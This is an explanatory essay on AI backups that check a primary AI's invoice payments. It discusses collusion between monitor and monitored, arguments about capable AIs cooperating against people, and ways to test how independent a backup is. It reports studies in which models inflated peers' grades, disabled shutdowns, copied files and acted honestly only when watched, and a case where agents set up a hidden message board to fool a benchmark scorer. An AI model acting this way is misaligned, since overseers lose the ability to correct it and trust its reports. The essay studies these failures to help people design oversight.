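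The primary and the backup can collude by explicit agreement. For example, the primary might ask the backup, in a log both can write to, to approve a doubtful payment in return for a later favour. They can also coordinate tacitly, without communicating. If the company scores both on the share of invoices paid on time, every block lowers both scores, and the backup can learn that approving benefits both. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that nobody has to program such behaviour, because it can result from agents competently pursuing their objectives. A backup may also protect the primary with no agreement and nothing to gain, which is unprompted favouritism. Cutting off messages would stop most agreements, and better scoring would remove the reason for tacit coordination, but neither would necessarily affect favouritism.

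### Outbidding a bribe

Economists developed the theory of collusion between people. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the working paper behind a well-known 1986 article, Tirole (1985) studies organisations where an owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. His main point is that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce its efficiency, because they weaken supervision and the flow of information to the top. For example, a supervisor who finds evidence against the worker can sell the worker their silence.

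In a simple version of the theory, the owner has to pay more for a report than the worker would pay to suppress it. If a report costs the worker L, and hiding a bribe uses up a share t of its value, the reward r must satisfy

r > (1 − t)L

Suppose a human clerk pays the invoices and a human inspector checks them, with the same error rates as the two AIs. Each reported error costs the clerk $300 in lost reputation, and hiding a bribe uses up a third of its value. The inspector can get at most $200 for keeping quiet, so a reward just above $200 for each proven error is enough to make reporting more profitable than taking a bribe. In 100,000 payments the inspector reports six errors, and the rewards come to about 1.2 cents per payment. The company's total loss is 7.2 cents per payment, compared with 12 cents if the inspector takes every bribe and 10 cents with no inspector.

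Punishing the clerk more harshly may not help. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) shows that a harsher punishment raises the bribe the guilty party is willing to offer, and with it the cost of preventing collusion. If a report cost the clerk $1,000, the company would have to pay the inspector about $667 each time. Six such rewards would use up the benefit of the inspection, unless the harsher punishment also made the clerk more careful.

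Kofman and Lawarree also compare internal auditors, who cost nothing extra but may collude, with external auditors, who cost money but do not collude. Suppose an external auditor rechecks 1% of the payments that the inspector approves, at $1 each, and always recognises an error. This costs about 1 cent per payment, slightly less than the rewards did. An inspector who takes a $200 bribe has a 1% chance of getting caught, so the audit deters the bribe only if getting caught costs the inspector more than $20,000, as losing a good job might well do.

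Preventing collusion is not always worth the money. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, consider an owner who cannot tell honest inspectors from dishonest ones and so must reward both for refusing bribes. If one inspector in ten would take a bribe, tolerating this costs the owner about $600 in missed errors per 100,000 payments, half of what the rewards would cost. The rewards pay for themselves only if more than one inspector in five is dishonest. Tolerance also gives clerks less to fear if they know that some inspectors take bribes. *Internal controls, collusion, and hierarchical structure*, a dissertation on the same trade-off, finds that where collusion is easy, adding a control can leave the owner and employees worse off in total even though output rises.

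A supervisor can also be paid not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) separates this from the usual agreement to misreport what the supervisor found. In the formula for the conditional miss rate, misreporting raises w, while not looking lowers d. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a backup has stopped looking or is just bad at its job.

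Not all of this carries over to AI, because a $200 reward would not motivate a language model. The nearest equivalent is the score that a developer gives the model in training, which a company that buys a finished backup cannot influence. Rewarding reports is also risky unless somebody checks them. The invoice backup makes 67 false blocks for each real catch, so rewarding every block would mostly encourage mistakes.

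Outside audits carry over more easily, but they are much less effective if the threat of replacement does not deter the backup. They then help only by finding errors, and auditors find very few in a 1% sample. Even if the backup let every error through, the auditor would find only one error per million payments.

The bigger gap is that the theory assumes a supervisor who wants something in return for protecting the system it watches. If a backup protects the primary for nothing, the company cannot use the theory to work out how large a reward would be enough.

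### Whether very capable AIs would cooperate against people

Some researchers think collusion will defeat any scheme in which one very capable AI watches another. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal, argues that AIs able to reason about each other's code will cooperate and leave humanity out.

In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs microscopic machines and another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its design through. If the checker can verify this commitment by examining the designer's code, it does better by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. People cannot make a competing offer of the same kind, because they cannot examine the code well enough to know whether either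 AI would keep its word. In a second version, which needs less theory, the design contains a new AI, and the checker can see that this AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

The two AIs can have reason to collude even if they want different things. Suppose each values getting everything at 1, getting half at 0.5 and being shut down at 0. If people would reward an honest report with something the checker values at 0.1, the checker does better by colluding for a half share whenever the plan has more than a 20% chance of success. The half share works like the bribe in Tirole's model, but it is too large for any owner to match.

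The argument needs both AIs to have goals that reach far beyond their tasks, which an AI that checks invoices may not have. It also needs the checker to verify the promise, which Yudkowsky says human-level intelligence could not do. *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* argues that this second premise is unnecessary because AIs could ally against humans without reading each other's code. That seems plausible, since people form alliances on much weaker guarantees. But people also betray their allies, so the conclusion is less certain without the premise.

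The engineer Eric Drexler takes nearly the opposite view. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he describes conditions that would make collusion a losing strategy even for a selfish superintelligent AI. Designers can largely choose these conditions. The right-hand column applies them to the invoice example.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Invoice primary and backup |
|---|---|---|
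| Few systems | Many systems | Two |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | One refusal is enough |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Depends on the vendors and on how the company scores the agents |
| Free communication | A few planned channels | Payment details go one way, refusals and reasons the other |
| Repeated dealings, with each other's actions visible | Single decisions with no history | Many payments, but the backup can judge each one afresh |
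| All of them know the situation | Each knows little about the others | The backup may know that it is checking an AI |

The number of systems matters because a problem stays hidden only if all of them stay silent about it. Suppose 20 different AIs check a design, any of them can expose a problem, and each has an independent 90% chance of staying silent. All 20 would stay silent only about 12% of the time. If they were copies of one model that all decided alike, the figure would be 90%. AI models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the figure for a real group would fall somewhere between 12% and 90%.

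Drexler's remedy also raises the number of false alarms. If each of the 20 checkers wrongly blocks 0.4% of payments, independently of the rest, together they wrongly block almost 8%. At $5 per block, that costs the invoice company 38 cents per payment, nearly four times what it would lose with no backup. Sending 8% of good designs back for another look would be a small burden if a bad design could kill thousands of people.

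Drexler claims that some arrangements resist collusion, and pointing out that others don't does not refute him. The more serious doubt is whether companies will use the resistant ones. Drexler expects them to, because dividing work among specialised systems with limited contact is often good engineering anyway. But an agent that works for days, remembers past jobs and shares tools with other agents meets few of the conditions for resisting collusion. Drexler's argument about the number of systems also barely applies when a single backup watches a single primary.

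Bengio and colleagues would remove the motive. On their account, two AIs collude because working together at people's expense helps each reach its goals, so a checker without goals has nothing to bargain for. They propose a "Scientist AI", which developers would train to explain data and estimate probabilities. To check another AI's proposed action, it would

1. list the plausible interpretations of a safety rule,
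2. estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and
3. reject the action if that probability is above a set limit.

The backup would keep no memory from one question to the next. Its operators could also ask what would happen if its answer had no influence on the world, so it could gain nothing by slanting the answer.

A system trained only to predict might still acquire a hidden goal, though Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to think this unlikely. A theory of the world with a goal hidden inside it takes longer to describe, and each extra bit of description halves its initial probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. Pursuing the goal would also tend to make the predictions worse. But both reasons apply to ideal training, which a real neural network only approximates, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this threat needs more research.

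The researchers proposing Scientist AI expect to start by adapting existing language models, which learned by imitating people and may have absorbed human-like motives. The full Scientist AI is a long-term plan, so a company could not yet buy one to check its invoices.

Even a checker with no goals could make the same mistakes as the primary. The proposal may also produce many false blocks, because the checker stops any action that violates even one plausible interpretation of a rule. If the rule is "pay suppliers what we owe them", one reading allows the company to pay the full balance early, but another says it owes only the next instalment. The checker would then stop every early settlement, even when a manager wanted it.

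### Models that protect other models

The most direct evidence on current models comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026), which tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All eight sometimes acted to save another AI from being shut down, though nobody had told them to. They had learned only that the other AI, the peer, existed and how it had behaved in the past.

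*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication by other researchers, describes six of the scenarios, which take place at a fictional AI company. In one, the model summarises a year of financial data for the peer and has to grade the results. The figures show steady losses, so the company's guidelines require a C, which triggers the peer's shutdown. In another, the model marks 20 of the peer's answers, which the researchers had designed to fail. In the others, the model has access to shutdown settings, is told whether anyone is watching, or has to tidy a server that holds the peer's files.

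Potter and colleagues counted four kinds of misbehaviour:

- giving the peer a better grade than it had earned
- changing a setting so that the shutdown would not happen
- behaving honestly only when the model believed that people were monitoring it
- copying the peer's files to another server against instructions

The grading scenarios come closest to a backup's job, because an honest verdict has consequences for the system under review.

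The rates varied widely. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's files in up to 97%. These are the extremes, and they cover only tampering and copying. For misreported grades and honesty that depended on monitoring, the researchers subtracted a baseline so that ordinary marking errors would not count as protection.

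Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when a peer was present, in 31% of trials on average, compared with 1% when it was alone.

Each model could find a record of its earlier work with the peer, summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Models gave clearly more protection to trusted peers, although every model Kahn describes also gave some to peers with a bad record. A backup that remembers months of good work by the primary could therefore be a worse judge of it than one that has just started.

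Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often openly refused to carry out tasks that would lead to the shutdown, calling them unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. If payments wait for the backup's approval, an open refusal only delays them, so it is much less dangerous than a false approval.

The replication reran five of the models and found the same general pattern, but often at different rates. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while some for Gemini 3 Flash were more than 20 points away. Potter and colleagues had also rerun Gemini 3 Flash with their set-up unchanged and no longer got their published results. Some of the variation is chance. The replication reports 50 runs per condition in one place and 100 in another, and at either size a rate near 50% can easily be off by 10 to 14 points.

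It also provides the best evidence that this is more than poor judgement. When the model Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and gave a justification in 99% of cases. A small language model classified the reasoning, so the exact figure is uncertain. But a backup that reasons this way has detected the problem and decided not to act on it, which is what w measures.

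When the researchers replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, four models protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI. That counts against the idea that AIs feel a special loyalty to one another. The result fits better with a reluctance to harm anyone, which safety training might have stretched too far, and which resembles a human manager's reluctance to fail a colleague.

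Changes to the model did not reliably solve the problem:

- In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected peers less, but not at every step up in size.
- More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peer more, and GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protect it less.
- In one small model, OLMo-3-7B, the total barely changed over three stages of training, but copying files became rarer and honesty that depended on monitoring became more common.

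The last result is a warning to anyone who tests for a single kind of misbehaviour, although it comes from only one model.

### How much the experiments say about real backups

A model that is placed in an invented company and told of a colleague's trust score and an impending shutdown may simply be continuing the story that the set-up suggests. Potter and colleagues list role-play as one possible explanation, along with patterns in the training data, an overextended idea of harm and a real motive to preserve others. Models that suspect they are being tested may also behave differently than they would in real work.

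According to Kahn, Google DeepMind researchers found in March 2026 that earlier results on models protecting themselves depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Without such language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. The team also ran the file-copying scenarios in two programs that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the peer's files. The behaviour therefore does not depend on special laboratory software, although the scenarios were still invented.

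A backup that sides with the system it watches can do harm even if it is only role-playing. If it approves a bad payment because it is playing a loyal colleague, the money is still lost. Whether the model was role-playing in a test matters mainly because a real job may never prompt it to play that part, in which case the failure may not occur.

The published rates are a poor guide to w for an invoice backup because an honest verdict in the experiments gets the peer shut down, whereas refusing a payment normally just delays it. The company could create a similar threat by accident, for example if it replaces the primary after a certain number of serious errors and the backup can read that policy.

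The backup might then favour the primary most when errors are most expensive. Suppose one in ten of the primary's errors costs $5,500 and the others cost $500, so the average is still $1,000. The backup reports the small errors it detects but hides all the large ones to keep the primary from being shut down. It hides only 10% of the errors it detects. If these were average errors, the loss would rise from 6 cents per payment to 6.6 cents. Because they are the expensive ones, it rises to 9.3 cents, and the backup loses most of its value.

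One possible remedy is to hide which model the backup is judging. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), a paper on a system in which several AIs analyse political debate, proposes removing the models' identities from everything the supervising model reads. The comparison with human employees suggests that names alone may matter little. Withholding the record of past cooperation and the consequences of a bad verdict may help more, and an invoice backup needs neither to compare a payment with an order. Starting a new session for each payment would keep the backup from building up such a record, but it would also stop it from noticing patterns across payments.

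### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

Many arguments against collusion depend on the systems being kept apart. In July 2026, a large group of agents at OpenAI turned out not to have been kept apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and records.

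OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into software by a specified route. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. While looking, they noticed traces of one another in a shared service that supplied software packages, and one agent set up a message board there.

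Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board. In about five days, roughly 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been learning how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could get passing scores on tasks they could not do.

The agents also divided up the work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, but METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it had run for a long time.

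This was not a case of a backup colluding with a primary, because OpenAI had not assigned any of these agents to check another. The agents were worried about the scorer, and they tried to fool it rather than get it to cooperate. They expected it to examine how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

The incident bears on the dispute between Yudkowsky and Drexler. The agents cooperated on a large scale through ordinary written messages, without verifying anyone's code, so not every kind of coordination requires such verification. But the conditions were almost ideal for cooperation by Drexler's criteria, because the agents were similar systems with the same objective, they could talk freely, and the scheme did not need everyone's support. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack. At least one refused after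 deciding the activity was malicious, according to a passage quoted in an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. Its refusal did not stop the others. In Drexler's scheme, one honest system can ruin the plan only if it can alert someone who can act.

An unchecked assumption that checkers are separate can account for most of the risk. If the earlier group of different checkers, each with a 90% chance of keeping quiet, grows to 50 and they decide independently, all of them keep quiet only 0.5% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that they share an unknown channel that makes them act as one, still with a 90% chance of silence, the overall probability rises to about 9.5%, nearly all of it because of the possible channel. Searching for the channel would reduce that probability much more than adding checkers, which would barely change it.

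METR's account has limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read an enormous amount of material. The terms of the inquiry excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes otherwise. One online commenter called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the NTSB gets after an air crash. These limits cast little doubt on the basic finding that the agents were in contact, since METR had the messages themselves.

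The invoice company should therefore look for every place where one of its agents can write and the other can read, such as a ticket system, the notes field in a supplier's record or a folder of temporary files. It cannot close every channel, because the backup has to read the payment and the primary has to receive any refusal. But it can restrict what they carry, for example by limiting the backup's reasons for a refusal to a short list of fixed codes. The primary would then have less information for correcting a payment, so more payments would wait for a clerk.

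## How people and organisations change when a backup exists

In the running example, the primary makes ten dangerous errors in 100,000 payments whether or not it has a backup. That may be optimistic. Staff who know that a backup will check every payment might test new versions of the primary less thoroughly, or give it unusual invoices that they used to keep for a clerk. If its error rate rises from f to f′, the backup lowers total risk only if

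f′/f < (1 − c2·g/(c1·f)) / m

The backup misses 40% of errors and wrongly blocks 0.4% of payments at $5 each, so the right side is (1 − 0.2)/0.4, or 2. If the error rate doubles, the primary makes 20 errors in 100,000 payments and eight get through. Those eight cost $8,000 and the false blocks cost $2,000, so the company loses the same $10,000 as it would with no backup. The benefit also disappears if the error rate stays the same but staff trust the primary with bigger payments, raising the average cost of an error to $2,000.

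A much smaller increase in errors is enough to cancel the backup's benefit if the backup can't catch the new errors. Suppose staff stop checking the supplier records that both systems read, and the backup misses every error that results. Four extra errors per 100,000 payments, a 40% increase, would then cancel the benefit.

### Why more guards might mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. One danger is a common-cause failure, because any new guard might be working with the attackers. Sagan's other two concerns are about how people behave.

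Social shirking happens when people make less effort because they believe others will do the work. In a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan notes that technical work on reliability rarely considers this. Unlike a duplicate machine part, a guard knows there are other guards and may make less effort as a result.

NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to notice the error. That is only a guess, since the reviewers may all have relied on the same wrong drawing.

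Overcompensation happens when people take more risks because they think a system has become safer. Sagan cites research that found more child poisonings after laws required child-proof caps on aspirin, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

Sagan's main case is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. Each joint in its booster rockets had two seals, called O-rings, to hold in hot gas. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather might stop the primary ring from sealing in time. Four senior managers at first supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold had made both rings less resilient, and both failed.

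Others explain the decision differently. The official inquiry stressed the pressure to launch on time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed procedures that treated a risk as acceptable unless someone could prove it was extreme. Sagan's account best explains why the managers changed their minds when they did, but it doesn't rule out the others. Managers under pressure to launch would have welcomed a reason to stop worrying.

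Organisations may also stop preparing for failures that a backup seems to make impossible. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how airlines considered the loss of all four engines on a Boeing 747 so unlikely that they taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The crew managed to restart them only after the aircraft had descended below the ash.

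Norman adds that dedicated workers will get round any safety measure that stops them doing their jobs, for example by propping open a locked door. The invoice backup encourages such workarounds, because a clerk has to clear 67 good payments for every bad one the backup catches. If the clerk releases two-thirds of the bad ones along with the good, the company loses as much as it would with no backup.

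### Bunn's reply

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's performance, but objected that nobody had public data on how much. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn compared this with versions in which each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value. If each of n guards has effectiveness e and they succeed or fail independently, the whole force's effectiveness is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ:

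| Guards | Each loses 15 points (Sagan) | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds a proportional loss more plausible because many sites have large guard forces, which suggests that experienced managers don't expect effectiveness to collapse. This is weak evidence, since Sagan's complaint is that managers are tempted to add guards whether or not it helps. But even in Sagan's version, a second guard improves security. Two guards do worse than one only if each guard's effectiveness falls by more than a third, from 75% to below 50%.

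Adding guards could also make each guard more effective. Some guards at US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. A traitor who could be disastrous in a force of five might make little difference in a force of 20. However, Bunn mentions evidence that plants had added guards after 2001 by making existing staff work longer hours and hiring in a hurry.

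Bunn's answer was to measure the effect in staged attacks on real sites. But shirking is the effect these exercises are least likely to reveal, because the guards know when one is happening.

### A simulation of Sagan's argument

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested the argument with a computer model. It starts with eight guards at sites that need ten. Security is the number of guards times their effectiveness, divided by the strength needed. Managers notice changes in security only after a delay, and they hire guards until the gap seems to have closed. With no side effects, this works. Ghaffarzadegan then added Sagan's three problems:

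- **Common-cause failure.** Once there are more guards than supervisors can control, attackers find it easier to infiltrate the force. Managers respond to the loss of security by hiring even more guards. Security rises at first, then falls before reaching its target.
- **Shirking.** Each guard's effectiveness drops to 70% when the force is 20% larger than necessary, and to 55% when it is twice as large. Security still reaches its target, but with far more guards. If infiltration is also possible, shirking makes the fall in security worse.
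- **Overcompensation.** When sites seem secure, managers open more of them and run them harder. When security slips, they cut back. By itself this does not make security collapse, but it brings the system to a point where infiltration can easily do so.

Ghaffarzadegan concluded that the model supported Sagan's arguments about common-cause failure and shirking, but not the claim that overcompensation backfires. In the model, shirking alone only wasted effort.

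The results on behaviour depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Managers can always overcome shirking by hiring enough guards because the model assumes that no guard's effectiveness falls below 55%. But by the model's figures, 12 guards at 70% are worth only 8.4 fully effective ones, so they protect the sites less well than the original ten did. Restoring the original level of protection takes about 17 guards. A company with one backup can't make up for shirking by adding guards in this way.

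In the model, overcompensation looks mild partly because managers notice falling security and cut back. But the invoice company makes so few dangerous errors that it might not notice for months if they doubled. The model also measures how well guarded the sites are, not how many there are. If managers open twice as many sites and guard each as well as before, security in the model stays the same, but attackers have twice as many targets.

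### When it pays to be less careful

People who relax because of a backup aren't necessarily being lazy. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks an AI's output and stops when more checking would cost more than it is likely to save. If κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, c the cost of an error that gets through and R the cost of fixing one, the worker stops when the share of outputs with an undetected error has fallen to

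κ / (c − R)

Suppose staff check the primary's payments in this way and leave one error in 10,000. The company then adds the backup, which catches 60% of whatever they miss. An overlooked error now does only 40% as much damage on average, so it makes sense for staff to stop checking earlier, when 2.5 errors remain in 10,000. The backup misses 40% of those, so one error in 10,000 still gets through, and false blocks raise the loss from 10 cents per payment to 12.

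The company still gains about 7 cents per payment overall, because in the same model it saves about 9 cents of staff time on each one. It would have gained about 4 cents if staff had kept checking as carefully as before. Checking less carefully is a reasonable choice if the company bears the whole cost of its errors. It is much less reasonable when the errors harm other people, as they would at a nuclear plant.

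This also assumes that staff know how good the backup is. If they believe it misses only 5% of errors, as it did in tests on made-up errors, they will stop checking when 20 errors remain in 10,000 payments (assuming the primary makes at least that many). The backup would actually let through eight of those, and the company would lose 82 cents per payment.

### Evidence from AI agents and their users

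There is very little direct evidence on whether people give AI agents more freedom because an automatic check exists. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that no earlier study had examined how developers decide on individual permission requests during their work.

Surveys suggest that developers would grant more autonomy to an agent with better controls. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of answers about what would justify more autonomy mentioned agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers and found that the amount of oversight they wanted changed over time. Neither result shows what developers do once a backup exists, or whether they then make more mistakes.

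There is more direct evidence that an AI checker can become less thorough. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs, each containing nine figures and written by another AI, against company filings. When Lijo gave the reviewer the writer's true error rate, it passed no wrong figures. When Lijo told it the rate was a tenth of that, it checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs. This was a small experiment with one model, but it gives a good reason not to tell a backup how reliable the primary is.

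*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested whether AI models leave work to each other. It gave three models problems along with a wrong answer that other AI "auditors" supposedly supported. With two simulated auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy on software problems fell from 100% to 23%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely. In 68% of these cases GPT-5.4's reasoning was valid, so it often worked out the right answer and then gave the wrong one. This is closer to conformity than to shirking, although some models also stopped working on the task. In either case, a backup should reach its verdict before it sees any others.

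### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to hold the primary to the standard it would have to meet with no backup. The company would count the primary's errors before the backup steps in, and approve a new version only if that count was low enough. At Morton Thiokol, this would have meant judging the launch as if each joint had only one ring. In Lijo's model, however, the company would spend 9 cents of staff time per payment to prevent 6 cents of errors, so managers would be under constant pressure to relax the rule.

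Naming who is responsible discourages shirking. One person could answer for the primary's error rate and another for the backup's misses, so neither could assume the other was dealing with a problem. But the people named also need the time and information to do the job. Ghaffarzadegan's simulated system recovered only when managers increased their capacity to supervise guards as they hired more guards. Similarly, an AI backup needs enough people to investigate what it blocks.

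A company should also log how often it needed the backup, because a good backup can hide the fact that the primary AI is getting worse. In one test in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a Llama 3.1 agent attempted a forbidden action in 82% of runs, but external controls stopped half of these attempts. Someone looking only at the results would have seen violations in 41% of runs.

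The log has to record real catches separately from false blocks. If the invoice primary's error rate doubles, total blocks per 100,000 payments rise only from about 406 to 412, which nobody would notice, but real catches rise from six to 12. If the company investigates whenever it sees 11 or more real catches in 100,000 payments, it has about a 65% chance of detecting the doubling, and about a 4% chance of a false alarm if the error rate hasn't changed.

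Even a careful log can't show errors the backup misses. If staff stop checking supplier records and neither system detects the false account numbers, the log will still show six catches while the losses grow.

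## How to test whether a backup is independent enough

Finding the errors that slip past both systems takes a test that relies on neither of them. It has to measure how often the backup misses the primary's own errors, how often it blocks good payments in real traffic, and what each kind of mistake costs. If adding the backup leaves the primary's error rate unchanged, the condition for lower total risk sets a ceiling on the conditional miss rate:

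m < 1 − c2·g/(c1·f)

In the running example, the ceiling on the backup's miss rate is 80% if a false block costs $5 and 20% if it costs $20. The backup misses 40%, so it is independent enough for a company whose false blocks cost $5 but not for one whose false blocks cost $20. Neither company needs the two systems to be statistically independent.

### False blocks and costs

False blocks are the easiest part to measure, because good payments are plentiful. The company can run the backup for a few weeks with its override turned off, so that it records a verdict on every payment but blocks none. A clerk then checks the payments it would have blocked. If 40 out of 10,000 payments would have been wrongly blocked, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.29% to 0.54%. At $20 per false block, that is between 5.7 and 10.9 cents per payment, and at the upper end the backup would lose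 money even if it caught every error. A trial on 100,000 payments with 400 false blocks would narrow the range to between 7.2 and 8.8 cents.

The cost of an error is harder to estimate from a few cases. If one error in ten costs $5,500 and the rest cost $500 each, there is a 35% chance that a sample of ten errors includes no expensive ones. The company would then estimate the average cost at $500 instead of $1,000, and the ceiling on the miss rate for $5 false blocks would appear to be 60% instead of 80%.

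### How many errors the test needs

Suppose the backup checks n of the primary's errors. If its true miss rate is m and the errors are unrelated, it catches them all with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. If it does catch them all, the 95% upper limit on m is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, roughly 3/n.

| Errors tested, all caught | Miss rate is probably below | Payments it takes to produce that many real errors |
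|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 1 million |
| 300 | 1% | 3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 million |

If the backup misses even one error, showing that its miss rate is below 1% takes about 470 errors instead of about 300. The errors also have to be separate events, so 20 payments diverted by one fraud count as little more than one error.

The 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode came from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In the running example, the company would lose 10 cents per payment with no backup. With the example's rate of false blocks and a cost of $5 per false block, the loss with a backup would be 2.9 to 5 cents, so the backup is clearly worthwhile and more testing would not change the decision. If a false block costs $20, the loss would be 8.9 to 11 cents, so the backup could either reduce the loss or increase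 it. If the true miss rate is 17%, a test would need roughly 1,050 errors to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below the 20% ceiling.

The company should therefore work out its ceiling before it decides how much to test. At $5 per false block, the ceiling is 80%, so testing the backup on ten real errors could be enough. If it misses four of them, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 70%, which is below the ceiling.

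### Collecting real errors

The errors used in the test must be found by some means other than the backup's own blocks, or the measured miss rate will always be zero. For example, the company could compare its records with statements from suppliers and have a clerk recheck a random sample of payments that both systems approved.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for failures that missed one. Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems, and it found three. A set of records left out of the search contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but finding four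 out of four known cases is weak evidence that the search catches most incidents. By the same calculation as for the backup, it could still miss about half of them.

### A worked test

Real errors are too rare to fill a large test, so the company adds planted ones. It runs the primary on copies of 4,000 past invoices, without sending any money. Many of these are part-paid or duplicate invoices, which the primary tends to get wrong. The primary makes 200 errors, and testers replace the other 3,800 payments with wrong ones of their own. The backup then checks all 4,000 wrong payments, shuffled among a much larger number of correct ones.

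The backup must check payments without clues to which ones contain planted errors, such as an unusual account number or a batch of payments that all arrive on a Sunday. The clerk who decides whether each of the primary's payments was wrong should not see the backup's verdict.

A joint failure is an invoice that the primary pays wrongly and the backup fails to block. The last column gives the number of joint failures expected if the two systems failed independently.

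| Invoice type | Primary's own errors | Backup missed | Planted errors | Backup missed | Expected joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-paid | 150 | 75 | 250 | 75 | 56 |
| Duplicate | 50 | 5 | 350 | 35 | 5 |
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 3,200 | 80 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 80 | 3,800 | 190 | 13.5 |

Separate tests would show only that the primary errs on 200 of 4,000 invoices (5%) and that the backup misses 270 of 4,000 wrong payments (6.75%). Both figures would be the same whether the backup missed none of the primary's errors or all 200. Only a test of both systems on the same invoices can show that the conditional miss rate, the share of the primary's errors that the backup misses, is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 47%.

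To find the number of joint failures expected under independence, Nogueira and colleagues multiply the two systems' failure counts, F₁ and F₂, and divide by the number of tests, T:

expected = F₁F₂/T = 200 × 270/4,000 = 13.5

variance = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂)/(T²(T − 1)) ≈ 12

The actual number, 80, is 19 standard deviations above the expected one.

Some of the excess may arise only because certain invoices are harder, so the company should repeat the comparison for each invoice type. If the systems failed independently within each type, the company would expect about 61 joint failures. Invoice type therefore explains most of the excess, and the company could remove much of the problem by sending part-paid invoices to a clerk.

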